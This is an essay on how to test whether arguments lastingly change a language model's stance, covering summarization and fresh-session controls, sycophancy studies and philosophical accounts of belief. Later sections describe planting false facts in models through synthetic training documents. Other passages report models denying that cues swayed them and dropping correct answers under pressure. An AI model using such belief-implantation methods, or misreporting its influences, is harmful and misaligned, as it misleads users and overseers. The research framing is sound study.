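The tester should start from saved transcripts on many claims and have several models summarize each transcript more than once, because summaries are sampled and can vary between runs. Results from one summarizer may not apply to another. When Satish and colleagues replaced an agent's history with a free-form summary, success on a set of programming tasks fell by 11 percentage points for a Qwen model and 12.7 for a GLM model, but by only 3 for Devstral. Each model read its own summaries, so the models could have differed in how well they wrote the summaries or in how well they used them. The tester could separate these two effects by giving every summarizer's text to every tested model.

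All summaries should have the same word or token limit, since a longer one has more room for reasons and reservations. The limit also has to be tight enough that the summarizer must leave something out. In Kwon's first attempt, the model received a single note of about 60 characters and returned about 90, so there was no compression to test. Testing both the product's normal limit and a much tighter one would show whether the result depends on how much the summarizer has to cut. The summary should replace the model's "yes" as well as the argument, so that the model can't still see its "yes" in a recent turn.

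As a control, the same summarizers should compress an equally long neutral exchange about promises, under the same instructions and limit. This accounts for any effect of mentioning the topic or reading a summary. In two further conditions, the model reads the full exchanges instead of summaries. If acceptance is 55% after the full argument and 10% after the full neutral exchange, the argument's effect is 45 points. If acceptance is 40% and 12% after the corresponding summaries, the effect is 28 points, so summarizing reduced it by 17 points.

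Someone who doesn't know the probe results should then read the summaries and sort them by whether they omit the view, state it without qualification, give reasons for it or include the reservations. Searching for particular words isn't enough, because a model can reword a qualifier without dropping it. One of Kwon's early scoring programs counted a qualifier as lost when the model had only changed "(unconfirmed)" to "pending confirmation". Reporting acceptance separately for each group would show how much of the apparent fading comes from summaries that left the view out.

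Publishing the summaries with the result lets readers check this sorting. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets a tester set the point at which compaction starts, add instructions for the summary, or use the model provider's own compaction, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. OpenAI's encrypted version, though, produces no readable summary to publish. The tester can then report whether the model still accepted the claim afterwards, but not whether it was reading a record of its view, a shortened argument or neither.

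## New sessions given only the conclusion

A tester who can't read a product's summary can write one herself. She opens a fresh context, adds a short passage about promises, and asks the stance probe. If two passages lead to different answers over many runs, the passages caused the difference.

### Five fresh contexts

| Condition | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Bare claim | A person must keep a promise even when breaking it would prevent serious harm to someone else. |
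| Attributed claim | You concluded earlier that a person must keep a promise even when breaking it would prevent serious harm to someone else. |
| Reasons only | A promise is worth something only if others can rely on it in hard cases. Someone who reserves the right to decide case by case has not really promised. |
| Full argument | The reasons, followed by the bare claim |

The bare claim and the attributed claim both give a new session only the conclusion. Comparing sessions given the bare claim with sessions given nothing measures the effect of an assertion without reasons. Comparing the two claims measures the added effect of telling the model that the view was its own. The "reasons only" prompt tests whether the model draws the conclusion without being told it, and the full argument shows the combined effect of the reasons and the conclusion.

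The stance probe asks about the same claim every time, so the model reads the conclusion in all five conditions. The bare claim differs because someone asserts it, which can matter a good deal, at least on factual questions. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a simulated user pressed a wrong answer on seven open models with growing insistence, then asked them to ignore everything the user had said. The wrong answer's probability stayed 30 percentage points higher than in a clean context, compared with 5 to 17 points higher in control versions that only mentioned the wrong answer.

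The new session given nothing from the old one checks the set-up, because agreement there should match agreement in the first probe. In Shnaidman's results, deleting the exchange restored the starting behavior in all 14 combinations of model and question set, while asking the model to ignore the exchange did so in only 2. In five combinations, the pressure had left a large excess, averaging 46 points. Removing the user's strongest push lowered it to 41, removing the medium one as well lowered it to 28, and it reached zero only when every push was gone. So software that carries over even one mild sentence from the old session can spoil the check.

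### How much of the shift needs reasons

Suppose the model agrees with the claim about promises 20% of the time with nothing supplied, 55% with the bare claim and 60% with the full argument. (These numbers are invented.) The full argument moves agreement by 40 points and the bare claim by 35, so the share of the shift that needs no reasons is

$$\frac{p_{\text{claim}} - p_{\text{nothing}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{nothing}}} = \frac{55 - 20}{60 - 20} = 0.875.$$

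The model's view shifts by 35 points when it reads only the conclusion, compared with 40 when it reads the full argument. A tester who had run only the full argument would probably have attributed all 40 points to the argument.

The reasons could still be persuasive on their own. If "reasons only" gives 50%, they also produce most of the shift, and either text could largely replace the other. A result of 24% would mean that the reasons do little without the conclusion. The five-point difference between 55% and 60% is also uncertain. With 200 independent trials in each condition, its 95% margin is about ±10 points, so adding the reasons to the claim might contribute nothing or as much as 15 points.

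The opposite pattern would be 20% with nothing, 25% with only the conclusion and 60% with the full argument. The conclusion alone would then produce only an eighth of the shift. A product that saved the conclusion but not the argument would lose most of the change by the next session, even if it recorded the conclusion perfectly.

Both patterns occur in a single model. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B four-option exam questions and a short note naming one of the options. Some notes gave only the answer, and others added a paragraph of reasons written by Claude Opus 5.5. When the note named a wrong option, the reasons were false but as persuasive as Claude could make them. The last column is calculated from Ni's rates using the formula above.

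| Outcome | No note | Answer only | Answer with reasons | Share without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right note corrects a wrong answer | 21% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| The same, with the model's own earlier solution in view | 9% | 23% | 71% | 24% |
| Wrong note overturns a shaky right answer | 5% | 28% | 40% | 64% |
| Wrong note overturns a secure right answer, note after the options | 1% | 22% | 40% | 53% |
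| Wrong note overturns a secure right answer, note before the question | 1% | 14% | 67% | 20% |

The share ranges from a fifth to four fifths, and much of that variation comes from details a tester might not think to report. A bare answer did more harm when it came right before the model's reply, while an argument did more harm when it came before the question. Testers should therefore put every passage in the same position, and preferably run the whole set in both positions.

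Every row except the second used a fresh context. In the second, the model could see its own earlier solution, and it mostly ignored a correction given without reasons but still followed one that came with them. So if a model needs reasons to follow a correction within a conversation, a tester can't assume it will also need them in a new session, where it can't see its old answer.

### Could the model supply the reasons itself?

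The claim that promises bind even in hard cases is old, so a model has surely seen arguments for it in training. When it reads only the conclusion, it may recall one of those arguments or make one up. Some of the 35 points would then come from reasons the model supplied itself.

I think this objection is right that the 55% shows the model didn't need the tester's reasons but leaves open whether it used its own. A tester can narrow this down by choosing conclusions whose reasons nobody could guess. For example, the argument that Maria must keep her promise to drive Leo to the airport could depend on facts about them that only the full version gives. If the bare claim changes the model's view about as much here as it does for promises in general, then the model reconstructing the argument for itself is a poor explanation of the change.

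Another control compares runs in which the model can write before answering with runs in which it is limited to a one-word answer and extended reasoning is switched off. If agreement after the bare claim falls from 55% in the first set to 30% in the second, writing first increased agreement. If it stays at 55%, the model didn't need to write out an argument, though it could still have computed something like one internally.

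Asking the model why it agreed won't establish the reason. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added short cues to moral choices and found that a model sometimes moved significantly against the cue. In 78% of those trials, the models identified the cue when asked about it afterwards but denied that it had affected them.

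### Could deferring to the claim be reasonable?

A model that moves from 20% to 55% when given only the conclusion might be treating it as testimony. People regularly accept claims without hearing the reasons, and often they should. For example, few customers ask for the mechanism when a pharmacist says that two drugs don't mix.

If we read the two percentages as degrees of confidence, which is generous because they are rates of agreement, the odds rise from 1:4 to 11:9, a factor of about 4.9. That is the right response to testimony from a source who gets such questions right 83% of the time, since 0.83/0.17 is about 4.9. It is easy to imagine such a source for drug interactions, but harder to say who would qualify for a disputed question about promises, and the speaker isn't identified in the prompt.

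As a control, the tester can change how strongly the claim counts as evidence. She can add that a coin toss decided which side of the question the note would assert. The note then carries no information, so a model that defers for good reasons should go back to about 20%. She can also vary the speaker. In Ni's experiment, attributing a wrong note to a professor or the session's organizer instead of another participant raised errors by roughly 10 points for a bare answer and 25 for an answer with reasons. The two authorities had almost the same effect. This suggests some sensitivity to the source, though confident wording had an effect at least as large.

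Giving new sessions an equally confident opposite conclusion ("a person may break a promise when...") tests whether the model follows any claim it reads. The comparison should use odds, because agreement that starts at 20% has much more room to rise than to fall. An effect as strong as the original conclusion's, but in the opposite direction, would lower agreement to about 5%. If agreement falls that far, the content of the claim hardly matters. If it stays near 20%, the model accepts one conclusion more readily than the other, perhaps because it can generate better reasons for it.

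Blandfort and colleagues ran matched pairs of this kind and found that the two pushes often did not have equal and opposite effects, which testing only one direction would have missed. In one set of questions, the models had to choose which of two groups to save. In 44% of the comparisons where a model initially showed no preference, it responded significantly more to a push one way than to the same push the other way.

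### Is the model only being consistent?

A model told that it reached a conclusion earlier may repeat it to stay consistent. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that this pressure toward consistency doesn't depend on anyone asking for it. The researchers planted a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn, then asked a different question. The planted answer shifted the odds of the model's answer to the second question.

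Telling a new session "you concluded earlier" that a claim is true may pressure the model to agree, so a test that uses only this wording can't show whether the model would agree without it. Giving other new sessions the bare claim, with no mention of the model, avoids that pressure, and the difference in agreement measures it. If agreement is 55% with the bare claim and 75% with the attributed one, "you concluded earlier" accounts for 20 percentage points.

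Attributing the conclusion to the model also tells it that someone holds that view, so the tester should include a version that names a different speaker ("another assistant concluded earlier that..."). Another version can tell the model that it had concluded the opposite. If the effect comes from consistency with the view attributed to it, the model should adopt the opposite conclusion too.

The effect of telling a model that an answer is its own seems to depend on the model and the task. Saying "your" made a large difference to GPT-4o in Wang and Koch's planted-answer trials. But Ni got a different result by showing Qwen3.5-27B its own correct solution before a misleading note. The solution protected the answer by 22 points against a bare claim, whether or not the prompt said that another participant had written it. Ni measured how well an existing answer held up rather than whether the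 model adopted a new one, and the data don't rule out a difference of about five points between the two attributions.

### Good reasons, bad reasons and padding

A full argument is longer than a bare claim and looks more carefully thought out, and either difference might account for the extra five points in the example. To control for both, testers can use a poor argument for the same conclusion, matched for length and tone, such as "People have made promises for thousands of years, in every known society, so a person must keep a promise even when..." If the poor argument also yields 60%, the quality of the reasons in the original argument added nothing.

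The evidence on whether bad reasons persuade models is mixed. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models adopted a pushed answer in 15.0% of cases when the user only repeated it and in 12.9% when the user added a fallacious argument. On matched questions, the fallacies did slightly worse than repetition. But Ni's false rationales raised errors on secure questions from 14% to 67% when the note came before the question. Claude had written each rationale for its particular question, to be as convincing as possible, so they were false but not obviously poor. A tester should have people rate her arguments before she decides which count as bad.

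Padding can also affect the result. Adding everyday sentences about fog and tomatoes to a bare wrong answer, in place of the rationale, lowered Qwen's errors by 4 to 7 points. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* tested filler in the model's own turn and found that text claiming careful deliberation, but containing no argument, gave a verdict much of the protection against pushback that a real rationale gave. A test that uses filler therefore needs to match it to the place where the argument would appear.

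### Tran's trivia experiment

Tran's study is the most detailed on how supplying an answer affects a model. Tran put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, then sent one of several second messages, keeping the first answer to each question the same across all of them. The model's first answers were right on 119 questions and wrong on 81.

| Second message | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 | Right answers lost, of 119 |
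|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Challenges it without giving another | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Challenges it and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Challenges it and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The bare correct answer did nearly all the work of correction, and the challenge added only 8. The bare wrong answer did more damage than the same kind of answer with a challenge attached. A challenge with no answer wasn't harmless, since it cost the model 71 right answers, but it gave the model no direction. (Most of the 15 right answers "lost" to the correct answer are scoring errors, in which the first answer was already right in other words.)

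Messages corrected the model mainly when they named the correct answer, and their wording hardly mattered. Across 27 everyday paraphrases, messages that named the correct answer corrected the model on 27.5% of all questions asked, compared with 2.6% for messages that named no answer. For example, "I think it's" followed by the answer worked, while "I think you might be off" mostly didn't. In every full-sized combination of model and question set that Tran kept, giving the correct answer corrected at least four times as many wrong answers as asking again or agreeing.

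Tran then tried to repair the 81 errors that remained after the model was asked again, using a third message. Continuing to ask had repaired only three by the tenth turn. A fresh chat containing only the original question repaired none, and neither did offering the model the option to abstain. It took that option on 94% of its persistent errors, but also on 62% of the answers it had right. Stating the correct answer repaired 75 to 95%, depending on the phrasing. Copying does not fully explain this, because giving the answer under another name repaired 77%, and the model repeated that name word for word in only about half of those cases.

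Two further rounds extended this to more questions and three other models. Tran fixed the models, questions and decision rule for both rounds in advance.

| Model | Errors | Asked again | Fresh chat | No answer supplied | Correct answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first set | 81 | 1% | 0% | 6% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, larger set | 230 | 3% | 5% | 3% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 160 | 1% | 0% | 9% | 89% |
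| Mistral-7B | 139 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 92% |

In the "no answer supplied" column, the user's message was a form of "I don't know". Tran had decided that a repair rate of 15% without a supplied answer would count against the finding. No rate reached 15% under the planned scoring, but the "I don't know" message had a rate of exactly 15% for Llama when a language model helped to score the replies. Nine of those 24 repairs were answers that the new scoring counted as right from the start, and excluding such cases lowers the rate to about 10%. In a later rerun on some 300 new errors for each of Llama and the larger Qwen, the margins of error ruled out a 15% rate for asking again, for the fresh chat and for abstaining, but not for "I don't know".

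Mistral's 72% is too high because Mistral often named the correct answer only to reject it. When a model read the replies in full, the figure fell to 55%.

Tran also inserted real sentences from documents about each question. Across four models, the best-matching sentence that contained the answer repaired 67 to 76% of the persistent errors, while the best one without it repaired 2 to 12%. The second result is hard to compare with "reasons only", because a sentence that lacks the answer may be irrelevant to the question. Sentences without the answer also cut accuracy to between 30 and 78% on questions the models had answered correctly.

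The last part of the study looks inside the models. As a model writes an answer, it computes long lists of internal numbers called *hidden states*. Tran averaged these over the words of each first answer and fitted weights $v$ that predict from them whether the answer is correct. With the weights then frozen, the readout at turn $t$ is

$$s_t = \sigma(v^{\top}\tilde{h}_t),$$

where $\tilde{h}_t$ is the rescaled average for the answer at that turn and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the readout tracked truth, it should rise only when an answer becomes correct. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that the model kept after being asked again. It also rose by 0.64 on answers that switched to the correct one, and it fell by about 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a right answer. On that model it followed the answer the model kept, whether or not the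 answer was true.

This part has the weakest support. Tran had fitted the weights on the same questions used in the test. On questions not used in the fitting, the rise on persistent errors shrank to 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and held at 0.20 for Llama. It was near zero for Qwen2-7B, negative for Mistral and Phi-4, and inconsistent for Qwen2.5-14B. In the three models Tran checked, the readout also didn't predict which errors would persist despite the correct answer. Tran didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the answers changed, so the result is a correlation and doesn't show what causes a model to keep an answer.

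### Why the fresh chat repaired nothing

In the result "a fresh chat repaired 0 of 81", the model had made the errors itself before the user had said anything except the question, so a fresh chat returned it to the answer it had started with. Tran's models also always chose the most likely next token, so the same question should get the same reply apart from small technical differences. The result is therefore not evidence that a model carries a view from one session into the next.

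In Shnaidman's experiment, deletion did remove the added attraction of the wrong answers, because the user's pressure had caused it. An empty context removes errors that came from the conversation, but not those that came from the weights. Neither result is evidence about whether a model would keep a view about promises after being given an argument for it.

The answers that worked so well for Tran also came within a conversation, after the model's own first reply. None of the messages gave a model only the conclusion in a new session. Ni's results suggest that a bare correct answer might do better in a new session, but Ni tested a different model on different questions.

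Giving the model a trivia answer also differs from giving it a moral conclusion. Someone who names the right painter gives the model a name it had failed to produce and may recognize as correct. The probe about promises already contains the claim and allows only a yes or no answer, so repeating the claim adds only the information that someone holds it.

### What is known about moral questions

No published study seems to give a model only a moral conclusion in a fresh context and compare the result with the result of giving it the full argument, though several come close.

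The closest test of this is Wang and Koch's planted-answer experiment, which sent each of 78 dilemmas in a new request with one line stating a position. When the line was "Some people think position X is reasonable", the share of trials in which X overtook the model's usual answer ranged from 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 47% for Qwen-2.5. For every model except Phi-4, this share was lower than when the line called X the model's own previous answer. So a moral position stated without reasons can change some models' answers in many trials. But "some people think X is reasonable" is weaker than asserting X outright, and the prompt also asked the models to justify their choice, which could lead them to reconstruct an argument.

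Blandfort and colleagues also used single prompts with no earlier conversation. Cues of about a sentence, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, shifted a model's choices about whom to save by 13 points on average. When they reran the questions without a cue, the choices shifted by about 1 point. The cues resembled a bare claim and were tested in both directions, but the study did not test arguments.

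In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a user stated the opposite moral verdict fairly confidently but gave no reasons. This changed GPT-5-mini's verdicts by 38 points more than the control did, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3 and Claude Opus 5's hardly at all. The effect was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were closely divided than on those where they all agreed. The models could see their earlier answers, which probably reduced the effects.

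The missing comparison would need little new material. Wang and Koch already have 546 written arguments, one for every position on every dilemma, but they presented them together with a reminder of the model's real answer. Testing each of their models with the argument but no reminder, with only the position stated, and with an empty context would show what share of the shift occurs without any reasons.

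## Whether a persistent change is a belief

Suppose a tester runs all of these tests and every one comes out in favor of persistence. The model still accepts the claim about promises after forty distractor turns, it rarely does so in the control, and most other claims give the same result. It is tempting to conclude that the argument convinced the model. The reasoning behind that conclusion has three premises:

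1. A belief stays the same when irrelevant parts of the context change.
2. Compliance fades once the pressure ends.
3. This change was still there after the pressure had ended and the subject had changed.

Therefore the change is probably a belief.

### From persistence to belief

The first premise, that beliefs last, supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Habits also last, so a change that lasts isn't necessarily a belief. The conclusion depends on the second premise and on an unstated assumption that the change must be either belief or compliance.

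How strongly persistence supports belief depends on how often a change would persist without one:

$$\frac{P(\text{belief} \mid \text{persists})}{P(\text{no belief} \mid \text{persists})} = \frac{P(\text{belief})}{P(\text{no belief})} \times \frac{P(\text{persists} \mid \text{belief})}{P(\text{persists} \mid \text{no belief})}.$$

If beliefs survived the distractors in 90% of trials and all other changes survived in 30%, a change's survival would triple the odds that it was a belief. If the other changes survived in 80%, survival would raise those odds by only an eighth. Nobody knows these rates for language models, but the rate for changes that aren't beliefs could well be high. Gemma never abandoned an earlier answer it could see unless someone disagreed with it. In the trials by Jeong and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B changed its view and kept the change in 87% of cases where the researchers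 used no persuasive tactic. If a conclusion given without its argument shifts a model's view as much as the full argument does, a lasting shift is poor evidence that the reasons convinced the model.

The second premise comes from research on people. In 1958, the psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished compliance, in which a person goes along to gain approval or avoid a penalty, from internalization, in which a person adopts a view because it fits their values. He predicted that people who only comply will express the view only while whoever influenced them can observe them. Kelman described a third process, identification, in which someone takes on a view as part of a relationship, so belief and compliance aren't the only options even for people.

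In a chat, the persuader's argument and any insistence that went with it stay in the model's input at every later turn, so the pressure ends only in the sense that the persuader adds no more. In Shnaidman's experiment, asking the model to ignore the pressure usually failed to undo its effect. A tester can get closer to Kelman's condition, in which the persuader is absent, by presenting the last probe as a question from a different person who hasn't read the conversation. If the model agreed in order to go along with the first user, its agreement should weaken.

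The first premise may be false of models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper on catching models that deceive, argues that model beliefs are unstable and depend on context far more than those of people or animals. If so, a model could have a real belief and lose it after a few trivia questions. Refusing to count something so fragile as a belief would make stability part of the definition of belief, and a test of stability then couldn't be independent evidence of belief.

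### When the view goes away

The inference that a model was only complying because it later reverted is even weaker. A chat can't change the model's weights, so an empty session brings back the original answers whether or not the argument convinced the model. Reversion therefore doesn't make compliance any more likely.

Suppose a woman hears the argument about promises on Monday evening, finds it compelling and cancels a plan because of it. On Tuesday she falls off a ladder and loses her memory of that evening. On Wednesday she gives her old view. She was convinced on Monday, but she couldn't stay convinced without remembering the argument. Hardly anyone would infer from her answer on Wednesday that she had only humored the speaker.

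People often forget their reasons for a conclusion but keep the conclusion. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that we rarely keep track of what our beliefs were originally based on. A model that keeps a conclusion after the tester deletes the argument is therefore doing what people ordinarily do. Conclusion-only prompts raise a different objection, because with those prompts the model never needed the reasons.

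Whether a persistent change is a belief also depends on what the belief is supposed to belong to. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list three candidates from the philosophical literature: the base model, an instance (the model plus the text in its context), and a persona the model takes on. If beliefs belong to the base model, no chat can change them, so persistence within a chat is never evidence of a changed belief. If they belong to the instance, an argument can change them, but a fresh session doesn't test whether the change lasts, because it starts a different instance.

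Smolin and Wilder offer some support for attributing beliefs to instances. They let a model reason about a case, then split the conversation into copies and questioned each copy separately. The models' measured beliefs shifted meaningfully during the reasoning, so a description of the base model alone would miss those shifts.

### What counts as a belief

Some philosophers hold that believing something means being disposed to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on language agents, explains that a dispositionalist asks whether a system's behavioral dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett ask whether the system's behavior can be understood as rational given those beliefs and desires. On either view, a stance probe tests one of many dispositions,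 and repeating the probe after forty trivia questions tests the same one again.

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist idea into a measurement. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, among them probabilities, decisions and bets. From some of the answers they inferred a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$, their formula is

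$$\operatorname{logit} P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how that kind of decision depends on the belief. The form is deliberately rigid, because with a flexible enough formula one number could encode any behavior whatever.

For the most capable models, the predictions put the held-out answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them.

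Their questions all had factual answers, and nobody argued with the models. But the fitting uses only the model's outputs, so a tester could try it on a moral claim before and after an argument. Suppose the stance probe implies that $z$ for the claim about promises rose from 0.2 to 0.7, and that earlier cases gave $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 2$ for advising a friend to keep a costly promise. The model should then give that advice 67% of the time, up from 2%. If the rate stays at 2%, no single belief explains both answers, and the change appears only in the probe.

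Interpretationists judge whether a model has a belief by whether its behavior is coherent, regardless of the mechanism that produces it. A critic could object that the answers agree only because the model rereads the same transcript before each one, but on this view that wouldn't count against the belief.

Another tradition separates belief from acceptance. In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), Michael Bratman describes someone planning a building project who assumes that every contractor will charge the top of the estimated range, to avoid running out of money. He would reason differently if offered a bet on the actual cost, so he accepts the high figure for planning without believing it. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), treats belief as a disposition to feel that something is true and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise.

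Acceptance describes a persuaded chatbot rather well. The model may be treating the claim as settled for this conversation, as it would a premise in a story. According to the 2025 paper on deception detectors, models readily read a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An accepted premise should survive trivia, which gives the model no reason to drop it. The model should be more likely to drop it when the purpose of the conversation changes, for instance when the user says that the debate exercise is over and her sister has to decide tonight whether to break a promise. A persistence test can't distinguish acceptance from belief unless it changes the purpose.

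This account is also hard to apply to models, because no stance probe can detect Cohen's feeling of truth. And both philosophers describe acceptance as something an agent does for a reason, so a person who doubts that models have beliefs should hesitate to say that they accept things, too.

On a third view, a belief is an internal state that represents a claim as true, so persistence in a model's outputs is only indirect evidence of belief. Geng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people's statements and behavior don't always match what they believe, and they leave models' internal states to later work. Internal evidence isn't decisive either, because Tran's readout from Qwen2.5-7B followed whichever answer the model kept, true or false.

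Some philosophers and computer scientists would rather avoid the word "belief". Murray Shanahan, in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), warned against using "believes" and "knows" freely for systems that generate likely continuations of text. This advice is easy to follow in persistence tests, because the change from $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ to $p(y \mid x, c)$ describes every result. Using only that description also keeps a tester from inferring "the argument convinced it" from "the answer lasted". A lasting answer to one repeated question doesn't yet require a term like "belief", but the advice is harder to follow when one inferred number predicts 16 kinds of output, since anyone who wants to use that regularity needs a name for it.

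### Better evidence than duration

Transfer to related cases is stronger evidence of a belief than a repeated answer. The argument about promises is based on people's need to rely on them. The same reason applies to a doctor who could prevent serious harm by revealing a patient's secret, although the conclusion never mentions doctors. It doesn't apply to a private resolution that nobody else knows about. A model that has adopted the reason should become stricter about the doctor's case but not change its view of the resolution. If it becomes stricter about both, it has probably become stricter in general. The tester should ask these questions in separate branches and repeat them in sessions that contain only the conclusion, to see whether the answers depend on the reasons.

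Counterarguments provide another kind of evidence, provided that the tester uses both good and bad ones. "People break promises every day" is a bad reply to the argument. A better one is that people can rely on a promise with well-understood exceptions, just as they rely on a ferry that doesn't sail in storms. The useful measure is the difference

$$P(\text{drops the view} \mid \text{good reply}) - P(\text{drops the view} \mid \text{bad reply}).$$

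It is near zero for a model that never moves and also for one that always does.

Models may be poor at distinguishing replies that change a person's view from replies that don't. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The paper measures their agreement with the real posters using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Because exactly half the replies had succeeded, kappa here equals the difference between how often a model accepted successful replies and how often it accepted failed ones. This difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 18 for GPT-5.5.

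From the published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the failed ones, while GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%. A tester who tried only weak counterarguments would call GLM steadfast and Gemini a pushover, though both told the two kinds of reply apart about equally badly. (The models were judging on behalf of someone else, and a reply that won over one forum user isn't necessarily sound. For a test of belief, people should rate the quality of the counterarguments directly.)

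The remaining check is whether the model's behavior matches its stated view. In Geng's study, when models' stated views shifted, their choice of tools often shifted too, though sometimes to a different degree. Jeong and colleagues found that a model's tendency to keep a changed view didn't reliably predict how much persuasion altered its later work. But that work was unrelated to the claim, so even a real belief might not have affected it. A fairer test would ask the model, without mentioning promises, to write the cancellation rules for a volunteer driving service. A model that believes promises bind even in hard cases should allow drivers few reasons to cancel.

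### Facts implanted by training

Training, unlike a chat, can change a model's weights. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Others ranged from plausible news stories to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The researchers compared three methods. The first left the weights unchanged and used a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude had written. The second edited particular associations in the weights. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. To test how deeply the model held the fact, the researchers checked whether it used the fact in related work, whether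 it stuck to it when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the fact resembled those of real knowledge.

Both the system prompt and the training passed the first check. When asked to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, the models based their answers on the false temperature. The direct edits mostly failed to carry over to tasks like these.

False facts instilled by the first two methods did not hold up when challenged. The researchers told the models to reason from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The models often gave up facts that came from a prompt but mostly kept those from training, apart from the most absurd ones. Extra reasoning time hardly weakened the trained facts in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length.

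A view that a model adopts during a chat sits in the visible context, as the system prompt did. The model could therefore pass a transfer test and still abandon the view under scrutiny, so transfer alone shouldn't settle whether the view is a belief. The comparison is inexact, though, because the planted facts contradicted things the model had learned in training, which a claim about promises may not do. One of the challenges also told the models to answer by what they "actually believe" rather than what they had been taught, so a prompted model that then drops the false fact may just be following the latest instruction. Slocum and colleagues studied only facts and leave moral beliefs to others.

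The study also examined the model's internal activations using standard probes, which are simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones. These probes classified both prompted and trained falsehoods as true, except for the most absurd ones. They therefore didn't distinguish falsehoods the model abandoned under questioning from those it maintained. A stricter probe, trained specifically to detect planted facts, missed only the most plausible ones from training. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a planted fact, because the probe could be picking up other differences between the synthetic documents and ordinary text.

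The trained models also kept defending 450°F against correct objections, and some tried to convince the other model. This resistance may still be evidence of belief, because dogmatic people have beliefs too, but it isn't what one would expect if the models held the view for good reasons. The resistance also wasn't uniform. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it.

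Training can shift a model's view lastingly toward a claim that the training text presents as false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents containing a made-up story, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning an Olympic sprint, along with repeated warnings that it was false. In a large Qwen model, according to the paper's abstract, the average rate of belief across a set of such claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. When models read the same documents in context, they recognized the claims as false. The warnings therefore worked only in context, where their effect ends with the session, while the lasting change went against them. A view that persists across sessions because it is in the weights may not be the result of persuasion.

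### A reformer's argument for a model from 1913

A modern model's training data includes centuries of debate on nearly every moral question, so a model that agrees with an argument may have learned to do so long before the chat. Researchers have recently built models that come closer to encountering an argument for the first time. *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk that popularized the idea, defines them as models trained only on material from before a chosen date. It suggests prompting them with hints of later ideas and observing their responses, though its examples come from science and literature.

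Several language models have been trained only on text from before a cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models limited to text from before 1918 and mentions Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) covers Classical Chinese, and its developers warn that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

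Suppose a tester asks a model whose training text ends in 1913 whether a schoolmaster may cane a boy for careless work, and it answers that he may. She then shows it an argument that a reformer made decades later. The reformer points out that the law punishes an employer who strikes a clerk for a mistake in the accounts. He argues that a child is weaker than a clerk and can't resign, so a school can't claim a right over him that the employer lacks. The model then agrees that caning is wrong.

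No published study seems to have tried this. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In it, talkie judged morally contested situations as good, bad or neither, but the subjects were the people who tried to predict its verdicts, and nobody argued with the model.

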